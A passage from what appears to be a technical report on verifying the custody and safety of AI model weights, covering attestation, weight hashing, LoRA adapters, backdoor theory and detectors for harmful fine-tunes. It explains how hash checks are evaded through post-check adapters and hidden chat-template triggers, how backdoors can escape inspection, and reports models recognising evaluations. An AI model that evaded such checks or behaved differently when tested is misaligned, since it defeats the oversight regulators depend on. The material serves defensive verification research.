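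The exchange resembles the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, except that permission expires. A machine must renew its permission on a schedule, and if it doesn't, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

Siddique describes a small public demonstration in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The key service released a key when he gave it an approved measurement, and refused when he gave it a measurement from a modified serving program, because that measurement was not on the approved list. An ordinary Python program generated fake attestation reports, the key was a placeholder, and the demonstration used neither a TEE nor any weights. OPAQUE's 91 public tests likewise use invented certificate authorities and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU's report. They are good evidence that the decision rules work as written, but not that a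 real machine would keep the key secret or wipe it on time.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. That would be much stronger evidence, but so far it is only OPAQUE's own account. Even on real hardware, the key service cannot distinguish a genuine report from one signed with a key extracted from a chip. Siddique also warns that if an approved program has a function that exports the weights, attestation will pass and the function will still work.

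### Which machine answers a request

Attesting a machine is of little use to a customer if a different machine answers the request, so Cohere uses encryption to control which machines can read it. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how each machine creates a key pair inside its TEE and includes the public key in its attestation evidence. The customer's software then encrypts requests to that key. According to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, a machine shares its private key only with others that have passed attestation. The load balancer can therefore send a request to any of these approved machines, but no other machine can read it. Cohere's app also displays a green shield for an attested vault, but Cohere tells customers not to rely on it as proof because nothing ties the shield to their own connection.

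Tinfoil runs a router between the customer and the models in a separate TEE. The customer verifies the router's attestation, and the router verifies each model machine's attestation before sending it any requests. The router's measured code specifies which public repository defines each model, so Tinfoil's other servers cannot redirect a model's name to a different repository. But the router accepts the newest release in that repository, so Tinfoil could change the weights by publishing a new release. Anyone who checked the public log could see the change.

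Prem, which sells a similar service, uses software that attests a model before sending a request and attaches a session number to link the request to the attestation. Prem says this does not prove every detail of how its servers schedule and share out the work.

### When the owner is the one under suspicion

A customer who runs all of Tinfoil's checks can conclude that genuine hardware started the published software and that this software read a weights file with a known root hash. This result is fairly strong, but the customer must still trust the hardware, the router and the serving code. It also depends on the customer and Tinfoil both wanting the check to succeed.

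None of these services was built to check an owner who does not cooperate. Cohere's *Security Model* aims to keep prompts and responses hidden from Cohere and the cloud company, and it treats attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk. The key-release designs protect the owner's weights from everyone else.

The hash check would be easier to use for oversight. A regulator could approve a configuration file that contains one root hash and require reports whose measurements match that file. The regulator would also have to review the serving code, because the operator could otherwise run a program that loads the approved weights and then alters them.

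Key release cannot stop a developer from running a model it trained, or a fine-tune of that model, on another machine, because the developer already has the unencrypted weights. Even if a regulator took the custodian's place in OPAQUE's scheme and signed every manifest, the developer would still have its own copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention two ways to make weights inaccessible even to their owner. The developer can destroy the unencrypted copy after encrypting it, but no attestation can show that it kept no other. It can also train the model inside a TEE from the start, so that no unencrypted copy ever exists outside, but their design leaves open how to do this.

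## Why a weight hash cannot tell a safe fine-tune from a safeguard-removing one

A regulator that holds the hash of an approved model can tell when a developer's weights no longer match it. But honest developers often update their models, so a mismatch is poor evidence of wrongdoing. The hash cannot show whether the new weights are a routine update or a copy that no longer refuses dangerous requests.

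Cryptographers design hash functions so that similar files have unrelated hashes. Otherwise, a forger could edit a file little by little and watch its hash approach the target. With a good hash function, changing one bit of the input flips about half the bits of the hash. In the usual encoding, "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit, but SHA-256 turns "hello" into a hash that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Someone who sees only the hashes cannot tell whether the originals differed by one letter or had nothing in common.

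For weights, the argument runs as follows.

1. If the operator changes any weight, the hash changes.
2. The new hash has no usable relation to the old one, whether the operator changed one weight or all of them.
3. A mismatch therefore proves that something changed, but not what, how much or to what effect.
4. A safe fine-tune and a safeguard-removing one both change the weights, so both produce a mismatch that looks the same.

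A verifier can learn slightly more from a hash tree than from a single hash if it has the tree's lower levels as well as the root. Spoczynski and Melara suggest comparing the trees of two versions so that a machine rechecks only the parts that differ. A verifier could use the same comparison to see where the weights changed, but not how the change affects the model's behavior.

### Two adapters of the same size

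Many fine-tunes use a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. The developer leaves the original weights alone and trains only an adapter. For each weight matrix W₀ that the developer wants to adapt, the new matrix is

W = W₀ + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns and A is a short, wide one with r rows. The number r is the adapter's rank.

*Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the dimensions for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, with adapters on two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers. At rank 8, that makes

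2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers for each matrix

65,536 × 64 matrices = 4,194,304 numbers in all

which is 0.06% of 7 billion. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about 8 MB, next to 14 GB for the model.

Suppose a developer trains one such adapter on customer-service conversations and another on examples of helping with dangerous requests. Each has 4,194,304 numbers and attaches to the same 64 matrices. The developer can merge either adapter into the model by adding BA to the original weights, so that it adds no delay when the model runs. Merging can alter all 1.07 billion weights in those matrices, about 15% of the model. The two merged files have the same length and layout, and their hash trees would differ from the original's in much the same places.

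Adapters trained for different purposes can change a model's weights by the same amount. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, built 38 adapters for a small Llama model, all at rank 8 and on the same kinds of matrices. Some were trained on good answers, and others were trained to prefer harmful answers that human raters had rejected. The harmful group complied with dangerous test requests more than twice as often. Paul also trained a group to prefer unhelpful answers. After the same number of training steps, the harmful and unhelpful adapters had changed the weights by the same amount. The shape and direction of the change differed between these two groups, as the next section describes, but measuring them requires access to the weights.

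Harmless changes, such as rounding to lower precision, also break the match. *FinLoRA* (2024) lists one adapted 8-billion-weight model at 16.08, 8.04 and 4.02 GB, depending on the precision, and each file has its own hash. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) presents a program that converts an unsafe adapter into a safer one, but the safer adapter would fail a hash check just as the unsafe one would.

### Proving something about the change

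An operator can prove more about a change than a hash reveals without handing over the weights. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, designed proofs that a fine-tune stays within a declared limit on the overall size of the change, its rank or the number of weights it alters. To prove the rank, the operator encodes the change to a matrix as a polynomial P(x, y) and commits to r pairs of simpler polynomials. The verifier then picks a random point and checks that

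P(x, y) = f₁(x)g₁(y) + … + fᵣ(x)gᵣ(y)

For matrices of the size above, a change of higher rank would pass with a probability below 2⁻²⁴³. In 500 trials, the check caught every attempt to pass off a rank-16 change as rank 8. The operator needed about six minutes to prove the limits for a fine-tune of GPT-2, and the verifier needed 10.5 milliseconds to check them. GPT-2 is thousands of times smaller than today's largest models, and the prototype only simulates part of the cryptography, so the time needed for a current model is uncertain.

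The customer-service adapter and the safeguard-removing one both have rank 8, so both would pass. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs constrain how the weights change, not how the model behaves. A strict enough limit on the size of the change would also limit its effect on the model's outputs, but they warn that the guaranteed bound can be loose. Paul's results are also discouraging, since the size of the change didn't show what the training was for.

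### A list of approved hashes

The natural fix is to run only models whose hashes are on an approved list. *BadEngram* (2026) tests a version in which the model's producer signs a list of hashes for all of the model's files. The check accepted an untouched production model. After an attack altered six blocks of weights, the check rejected the model and flagged exactly those six. But it cannot detect malicious files that the producer signed.

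An approved list therefore relies on whoever signs its entries to judge which fine-tunes are safe. If the developer signs them, an executive who wants a model without refusals can approve one. An outside signer would have to work out whether each fine-tune is safe. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose adding a supervising processor to AI chips, but doubt that it could always make this judgement, because some notions of a "safe" model are too imprecise for a program to check.

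The burden depends on how many variants the developer makes, and adapters make variants cheap. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would need about 354 GB of storage, against 35 TB for 100 full copies. Suppose a developer offers 100 adapters, serves each at three levels of precision and retrains them four times a year:

100 × 3 × 4 = 1,200 new entries a year

At one working day of testing per entry, this would occupy five or six full-time reviewers. A regulator could staff that for one developer. If an attested machine does the rounding, the regulator could also review the rounding program once and accept its output from any approved model, which would cut the total to 400 entries. Combinations of adapters would be harder to manage. If customers may load two at once, 100 adapters give 4,950 pairs, and testing each adapter alone does not show how a pair behaves.

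A list of approved weights is unworkable for training because the weights change at every step. A run with 5,000 steps produces 5,000 versions, most of which exist only briefly. Machines that only serve finished models can refuse unlisted weights by default, if those models are few and the operator can wait for approval. A research cluster has to run unlisted weights, so a developer could train a model there that does not refuse harmful requests and use it on the same machines.

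A softer form of refusal might leave the same gap. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip without a valid licence could still allow basic uses, for instance by working only in small clusters. That would spare ordinary users much of the trouble. But *FinLoRA* reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model in 4-bit form takes about 43 GB of memory, which fits on a single H100, so a rule that exempts small clusters would still let people remove safeguards from many models.

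### When the hash matches but the behaviour differs

A matching hash can also mislead, because the operator can add an adapter after the check. Hu and colleagues describe keeping the original weights in memory and swapping adapters in and out as needed. An adapter swapped in this way could remove the model's refusals.

Instructions and settings also shape a model's behaviour. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) hashed six parts of a small AI system and changed things the hashes did not cover. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, changed 33% of the outputs. Adding an instruction through the chat template, the code that formats a conversation for the model, changed 78%. The hash check passed both times. Su and colleagues then hid an instruction in the template that took effect only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On ordinary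 tests, the system made the same decisions as before. On 58 prompts with the trigger, 86% of its outputs were harmful, and the hashes still matched. The check also failed after a reworded system prompt and a minor library update, although neither changed any decisions.

The models were small, the tasks were artificial, and no hardware signed the hashes. But the result should hold for larger models, because a hash can only detect changes to what it covers. *ShadowLogic* (2025) makes a similar point about the computation graph, the list of operations a machine applies to the weights. An attacker can alter this graph without changing any weights.

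A machine can measure most of these parts too. The table extends the list that Su and colleagues recommend.

| Part of the system | What a machine can hash | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | The original weights and the adapter together | Adapters loaded after the measurement |
| Standing instructions | The full prompt, including the chat template | What users type |
| Tools | Tool descriptions and the code that chooses between them | What an outside tool returns |
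| Searchable documents | The search rules and a snapshot of the collection | Live sources such as the web |
| Serving code | Library versions, the packaged program and the computation graph | Flaws that reviewers missed |
| Sampling settings | The settings file | Settings that a request can override |
| Output filters | The filter's code | Output copied before it reaches the filter |

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that covers several of these at once. It hashes the original weights together with the adapter, then signs a statement linking this hash, the system prompt and the user's input to the output. It hashes the weights only once, at start-up, so it would miss later changes to them.

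### What the backdoor theorem rules out

Even a verifier with access to the weights cannot always tell whether a fine-tune is safe by inspecting them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that inspection can miss a backdoor. In the paper's scenario, a client pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into two classes. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key flip the model's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one.

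If the inspector can only send inputs and read the answers, such a backdoor is possible in any classifier. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography requires the same assumption. The company adds a component that checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature. Ordinary inputs have practically no chance of containing one, so the model behaves normally until someone with the signing key supplies one. Without the key, no efficient search will find an input for which the original and altered models give different answers.

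An inspector who can read the weights might notice the added component. For that case, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result about a narrower class of models, trained with a method called random Fourier features. These networks have one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and then keeps fixed. A dishonest trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random draw, using a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. If they are right, an inspector cannot find the backdoor even with every weight and all the training data.

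A clean inspection therefore cannot prove, in general, that a model has no hidden behaviour. A regulator could approve a file with a backdoor, and its hash would match at every later check. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build networks that the usual training methods leave unchanged.

The theorem concerns a trainer who sets out to hide something, so it does not make ordinary fine-tuning undetectable. If a model has lost its refusals, anyone who can send it a few dangerous requests will notice. The stronger result also does not carry over directly to current language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it relies on a single layer of weights with a known random distribution, whereas a trained model has many layers and their distribution is not known. Versions for language models exist, but they depend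 on a form of program obfuscation that remains impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another language-model backdoor, which no efficient inspector can trigger without the key, but notes that it is not fully undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note another weakness in the lattice-based construction, which is that someone without the key can find inputs that fool the model at least as well. Their own backdoor avoids this and works in deep networks. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the altered model from one without the backdoor. But the backdoor needs a fixed random first layer, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences very much, and whole-number inputs. It also lets its owner find very different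 inputs that the model treats as nearly identical, which is quite different from a secret phrase that switches off refusals.

Whether a defender can find a backdoor also depends on how the attacker plants it. Kaneko (2026) studied attackers who can only label training examples as triggers or non-triggers, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If the model can learn the trigger rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way. This is reassuring about outsiders who slip bad data into a training set, but much less so about a developer under examination, who can also edit the weights directly or choose the random numbers. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which a careful developer would keep secret.

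### Lineage and behaviour

Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking how an operator made a model and checking how the model behaves. A new fine-tune needs both checks, because each can catch problems the other misses.

A lineage record, if chips can produce one (a later section covers the designs), would expose an operator who trained on thousands of harmful examples. But a hash of the training data, like a hash of the weights, doesn't show whether the contents are harmful, so somebody has to read the data. Paul cites earlier work in which as few as ten adversarial examples weakened a model's safeguards, and a reviewer could easily miss ten among millions. The record would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply them or several parties could generate them together. For models without records, *Training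 Leaves Traces* (2026) estimates from the weights whether one model descends from another, but ancestry alone doesn't show what the later training did.

Tests of behaviour will catch a model that has plainly lost its refusals, but they are weak against a hidden trigger. Su and colleagues give a bound. Let ε be the average difference between the outputs of the approved and altered systems on the kind of prompts that the tester uses, on a scale from 0 to 1. With N random prompts,

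how much more often a test flags the altered system than the approved one ≤ N × ε

If a trigger appears in one prompt in a billion, a tester who sends a million prompts gains an advantage of at most 0.1%. A better judge of the answers doesn't help. When Su and colleagues replaced simple scoring rules with the language model GPT-5-nano, 94% of the altered systems' outputs passed, up from 89%.

Lineage therefore matters most for triggers, which tests are unlikely to find, while tests can reveal the effect of harmful examples that a reviewer of the data missed. Once both checks are complete, the weight hash is still useful because it ties their results to one file. A verifier who finds the same hash on another machine, with the same measured instructions and serving code, does not have to repeat the checks.

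## Experiments on telling harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones

A weight hash can link a model on one machine to the result of a safety check done on another, but somebody has to do the check first. A machine that attests its software could run the check itself, since it may hold the training data, the weights before and after training, and the working model. Researchers have tested how well each of these can be used to tell harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones.

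### Harmless data can also weaken refusals

Harmful and harmless fine-tunes overlap. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also weakened models' safeguards, though less than harmful data did. Some later studies found much larger effects. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two versions of Llama 3 refused every harmful request in a test. After training on 100 harmless examples, one complied with 60% of the requests and the other with 86%, while their other abilities declined far less. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that in models that process speech, the success rate of harmful requests rose from single digits to up to 87%. The researchers had selected the harmless recordings, so a typical dataset would probably do less damage.

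*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) draws on earlier work for one explanation, which is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the weights. Later training could then disturb those effects without changing much else.

Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always remove a model's safeguards. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), harmless conversations removed the safeguards of four models that had received an experimental kind of safety training. One model's harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. But *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that a standard Llama 3 model complied with 75% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Some of the difference may be because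 that experiment retrained all the weights and the first trained only an adapter, but the two also used different data and tests.

A developer who means no harm and uses data no reviewer would object to can therefore still end up with a model that answers dangerous requests. A developer who wants such a model can also choose data that looks innocent. A regulator should care mostly about how fine-tuning changes the model's behavior, but detection studies generally label their test models by what the researchers trained them to do. If a detector flags a "harmless" fine-tune because it has accidentally lost some of its refusals, the study counts this as a false alarm.

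### What the training data shows

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini tested detection on eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes of OpenAI's GPT models. They copied the harmful ones from earlier research and chose them to be hard to detect. Each training example looked harmless by itself, and several of the models misbehaved only when a request took a particular form. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets. In one where 1% of the examples taught the harmful behavior, it flagged some of the other examples but none of that 1%.

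Egler and colleagues then gave the job to an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read the data, question the model as it was before and after fine-tuning, and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt the test to anything suspicious in the data. It ended each audit by giving a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits of every fine-tune for each set of tools, 260 in all, and set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the audits of harmless fine-tunes raised a false alarm.

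| What the agent could use | Audits of harmful fine-tunes that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Questions to the two models | 1.4% |
| The standard test | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and the standard test | 35.6% |
| Data, questions and an adapted test | 47.7% |
| All of these tools, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The data helped most when the agent could act on it. In several audits, the agent worked out from the examples what phrasing would get a harmful answer, then used that phrasing and got one. Repetition also helped. When a final audit reviewed the results of ten earlier ones, using only the data and questions, the detection rate with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4%.

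The 1% false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate because it reflects one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless fine-tunes. Even if the audits had been independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Some of the high scores for harmless models were also justified. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful.

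All of this assumes that the agent sees the data the developer used. OpenAI can be sure of that because its customers upload their data to its service. A developer under examination could show the agent a clean dataset instead, so a regulator would need a lineage record that ties the dataset's hash to the weights.

### Comparing the weights before and after

The weights are harder to substitute than the data, because the machine needs the real ones to run the model. If a verifier's program subtracts the original weights from the new ones, it gets the change that fine-tuning made. A standard method, the singular value decomposition, splits the change ΔW in each matrix into simple parts:

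ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each σ is the strength of one part of the change, and u and v give that part's direction. The strengths describe the shape of the change, such as whether a few parts dominate. Paul's harmful and unhelpful adapters differed in both strength and direction.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) used such measurements to find backdoors in adapters for three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. They reduced each adapter to 20 numbers and trained a simple classifier on these numbers. The classifier correctly labelled every adapter in a separate test set as harmless or backdoored without running any of the models, but it had already seen examples of both kinds in training.

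Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, ran a much broader test on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They first made reference fine-tunes of three kinds, which learned to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do ordinary tasks. They averaged the changes in the first kind into a harmful reference, and those in the other two into a harmless one. For an unknown fine-tune, their program finds the mixture of the two that comes closest to its change in weights:

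change ≈ a × harmful reference + b × harmless reference, with a and b not negative

score = a ÷ (a + b)

Bao and colleagues calculated the score for 760 fine-tunes whose training data ranged from entirely harmless to entirely harmful. The ranking by score almost matched the ranking by share of harmful data, with a correlation of at least 0.986 in every model. To rule out the possibility that the score only showed whether a model had seen dangerous requests during training, they trained pairs of models on identical requests, with one model learning to comply and the other to refuse. The score also separated the models trained to comply from those trained to refuse.

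They report the separation as an AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful fine-tune scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC was 0.988 for the pairs and 0.911 for a comparison of harmful with ordinary fine-tunes. It was almost 1 when they drew the test data from sources that the references had not used. But AUROC does not measure how many harmful fine-tunes a detector catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of the same width, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about a third of the harmful fine-tunes at an AUROC of 0.911 and about four fifths at 0.988.

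In the main experiments, nobody had tried to hide anything. Bao and colleagues also tested models with a backdoor, which produced toxic answers nearly every time a secret trigger appeared and almost never otherwise. The AUROC for these models fell to 0.232, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so they usually looked less suspicious than the harmless ones. Adding examples of the same backdoor to the references raised the AUROC to 0.721, but a verifier who does not know what kind of backdoor to expect would have no such examples.

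Earlier detectors did badly on the same fine-tunes. A measure of the shape of the change, based on Paul's work, scored only 0.63 to 0.68, and a classifier built to find backdoored adapters did worse than guessing. A high score on a detector's own test set is therefore weak evidence that it will work on other people's models. This also applies to Bao and colleagues' method, which nobody has yet tried on a model trained by reinforcement learning or on one with more than 32 billion weights.

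In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the change in weights to monitor a model in use. They take the 20 strongest directions of that change from each of two matrices in every layer. As the model runs, their program measures how closely the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) line up with each direction. The program records the highest and lowest values that ordinary prompts produce and flags any prompt with a value outside that range.

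In nine experiments with backdoored models, the program flagged 93% to 100% of the uses of a trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. These rates are per prompt, so they cannot be compared with Egler and colleagues' rates, which are per audit of a whole fine-tune. The backdoors were secret, but whoever planted them was not trying to evade this monitor. The program did less well on models trained to forget a topic, flagging 36% to 95% of questions about it.

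Zhong and Raghunathan also prove a limit on the false alarms. The chance that the nth ordinary prompt sets a new high on a given direction is 1/n, and the chance of a new low is the same. With t directions, this gives

false-alarm rate ≤ about 2t/n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the formula guarantees an alarm rate of at most 1% only after 256,000 ordinary prompts. The real rate can be much lower, because the formula counts each direction's alarms separately even when they coincide. Bao and colleagues adapted the method to test whole fine-tunes, a task it was not designed for, and got an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.66.

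### Looking inside the running model

Activations can also show whether a model still has the internal structure that safety training creates. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, built a scanner that gives a model matched pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, and calculates

separation = difference between the two groups' averages ÷ typical spread within a group

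A model passes if its separation is above 3.5. Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, tried the scanner on 14 public models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Seven were official versions with safety training. The other seven had never had safety training or had lost it, and their makers had not concealed this. The scanner flagged five of those seven and one of the official models. That official model complied with 95% of the harmful requests in a separate test, so flagging it was arguably correct. When Messenger recalculated the thresholds for each model from the other 13, the scanner classified ten of the 14 correctly (71%).

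One of the two models it missed was an uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3.1. Internally, this model still represented harmful requests differently from harmless ones, with a separation of 5.45, close to the original's 5.67, but it complied with 97% of harmful requests. A second check, which compares the direction of the separation with that in a trusted original, caught the other missed model but not this one. The measurements are also noisy, and in 26 of 42 cases the margin of error included the pass mark.

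The scanner has one clear advantage over a hash because it tolerates harmless conversions. Rounding Llama 3.1's weights from 16 bits to 4 changed the separation by at most 4.4%.

A good detector should also ignore changes that have nothing to do with safety. *CANARY* (2026) tests this by training a model on harmful medical advice, on a harmless legal persona and on random text. Its detector, which reads a model's internal states, gave no signal for the persona or the random text. By comparison, checking the model's answers revealed the harmful medical training only when at least 7.5% of the data was harmful. On Bao and colleagues' fine-tunes, however, the *CANARY* method reached an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.73. Ordinary training data may also make detection harder, because it often includes unrelated material. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that another method, which compares activations before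 and after fine-tuning, performs worse on such mixed data.

### Testing the answers

Behavioural tests measure a fine-tune's effect directly and need no access to the weights. Egler and colleagues' results are discouraging for cases less obvious than a loss of refusals, since their standard test caught fewer than a fifth of the harmful fine-tunes when the agent could not see the data.

A tester who has both the original model and the fine-tuned one can compare them. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) does this to find models trained to slip biased content into one kind of task. It repeatedly raised a false alarm on one of 30 clean models in one experiment and one of 48 in another, because it flagged words from harmless training as bias. When its list of tasks left out the affected one, it missed most of the poisoned models.

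Recent models also tend to detect when they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this a key issue for alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a broader decline in how well models can be monitored, based on pre-release tests. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

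Models may behave no differently when they suspect a test, but Anthropic has looked for signs that they do. In 43% of the audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The evaluation company Apollo Research saw so much awareness in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, that it doubted its tests could reveal much about alignment without substantial further work, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

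For a regulator, the danger is a fine-tune that refuses dangerous requests from testers but answers them for users. None of these figures comes from a model fine-tuned to do this, so they don't show how common it is, but they do make a clean result less convincing when the model could recognise the test. AISI has built a tool that makes tests look more like ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internals, to detect awareness of being tested that the model does not put into words. Software inside a TEE could have that access even if the evaluators did not.

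### How often an alarm would be right

Harmful fine-tunes are probably rare among the many that an honest developer makes, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. The previous section's example had 1,200 new files a year for a regulator to approve. Suppose that 12 of them are harmful and that the regulator uses Egler and colleagues' best auditor, with its 56.2% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate:

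harmful files caught: 12 × 0.562 ≈ 6.7

false alarms: 1,188 × 0.01 ≈ 11.9

share of alarms that are right: 6.7 ÷ (6.7 + 11.9) ≈ 36%

The regulator would investigate about 19 files instead of 1,200 and miss about five harmful ones. The share depends heavily on both assumptions. The second row of the table uses the detection rate that Egler and colleagues measured at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Harmful files among 1,200 | False-alarm rate | Harmful files caught, on average | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
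|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1% | 6.7 | 11.9 | 36% |
| 12 | 5% | 7.2 | 59.4 | 11% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.6 | 12.0 | 4% |

A regulator could manage a dozen false alarms a year if each one only led to a closer look, but they would be a serious problem if every alarm shut down a model or counted as a treaty violation.

The misses are more worrying when the developer is the suspect. It needs only one unsafe model and can submit several versions. If the audits were independent, the chance that at least one of three versions passes would be

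1 − 0.562³ ≈ 82%

The verifier would therefore have to record failed versions and treat repeated failures as evidence. It would also have to know that the developer was not testing versions on a private copy of the auditor.

### Running the checks inside a TEE

Each of these checks is a program that reads private files and produces a short result, so in principle it could run inside a TEE that releases only the result. The researchers ran the checks on ordinary machines or through public services, so the costs below are for unprotected hardware.

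| Check | What has to be inside the TEE | What comes out | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent (Egler and colleagues) | Training data, both models and the auditor's own model | A score from 0 to 10 | $1 and several minutes for a simple audit |
| Comparison with references (Bao and colleagues) | Both sets of weights and the references | One number | A read through the weights, plus 12 to 24 reference fine-tunes for each original model |
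| Monitoring during use (Zhong and Raghunathan) | The running model and the directions from its weights | A count of alarms | Under 0.1% more arithmetic for a model with 7 billion weights |
| Activation scan (Messenger) | The running model and, for the second check, measurements from the original | Pass or fail | 10 to 40 seconds on one A100 GPU |
| Standard test of 330 requests (Egler and colleagues) | The running model and a program that judges its answers | The share of harmful answers | 33 to 50 minutes on one A100, at the speed of Messenger's smaller test |

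The monitoring figure is a rough calculation. Comparing each token's activations with 40 directions in each of 32 layers, at 4,096 numbers per direction, takes about 5.2 million multiplications, while running the model takes about 7 billion per token.

If the slowdowns that Asad and Grunseid measured on a single GPU carry over, a $1 audit would cost between $1.01 and $1.64 in confidential mode, depending mostly on how well the software is configured. Egler and colleagues paid an average of $120 for each fine-tune, so the audit would still be a small part of the total cost.

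The auditing agent is the hardest to keep private. It normally sends what it reads to an outside company's model, which would reveal the training data to that company. To prevent this, the auditor's model would also have to run inside the TEE, which means that either its owner hands over the weights or the verifier uses an open model. The open model that Egler and colleagues tried, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion weights, was much worse at drawing out harmful behavior from harmful fine-tunes. Open models have improved a lot since then, so that result is probably out of date. The agent's written report could also leak training data by quoting it, but a score from 0 to 10 reveals less than four bits of information.

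Bao and colleagues' check costs little to run, but preparing for it is awkward. Every original model needs its own set of reference fine-tunes, with four to eight of each of the three kinds. At $120 per fine-tune, a set would cost between $1,440 and $2,880, though sets for the largest models would cost far more. Somebody would also have to make several deliberately harmful versions of each new model and keep them from leaking.

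A TEE could also hide the test requests and references from the developer, which could train its model to pass if it knew either. A verifier would therefore prefer to load them in encrypted form and release only the result. The developer would still have to approve the program that reads its weights, so the two sides could agree on public code and keep only the test requests and references secret. Because these would be on a machine the developer owns, their secrecy would depend on the security of the hardware.

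## Designs for chips that certify training and use

A safety check on a fine-tune is of little use if the operator can show the verifier a clean dataset instead of the real one, or not disclose the fine-tune. Several design studies describe how accelerators could keep records that make both deceptions difficult. An operator could in theory prove the same things with cryptography alone, but Ammann and Dalrymple consider this far too expensive for AI, so the designs depend on hardware. They are still mostly plans, and some depend on solving open problems.

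### Snapshots of the weights at random times

Each chip in a large training run holds a piece of the model's weights, and the piece changes at every training step. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using these pieces as evidence:

1. At a random moment, the chip's firmware briefly freezes its work and copies the piece of the weights to the operator's own storage.
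2. The firmware hashes the copy and keeps the hash on the chip, in memory that nothing else can write to.
3. Later, an inspector picks some of the operator's chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for physical tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator has to produce the matching piece of the weights and a training history that leads to it.

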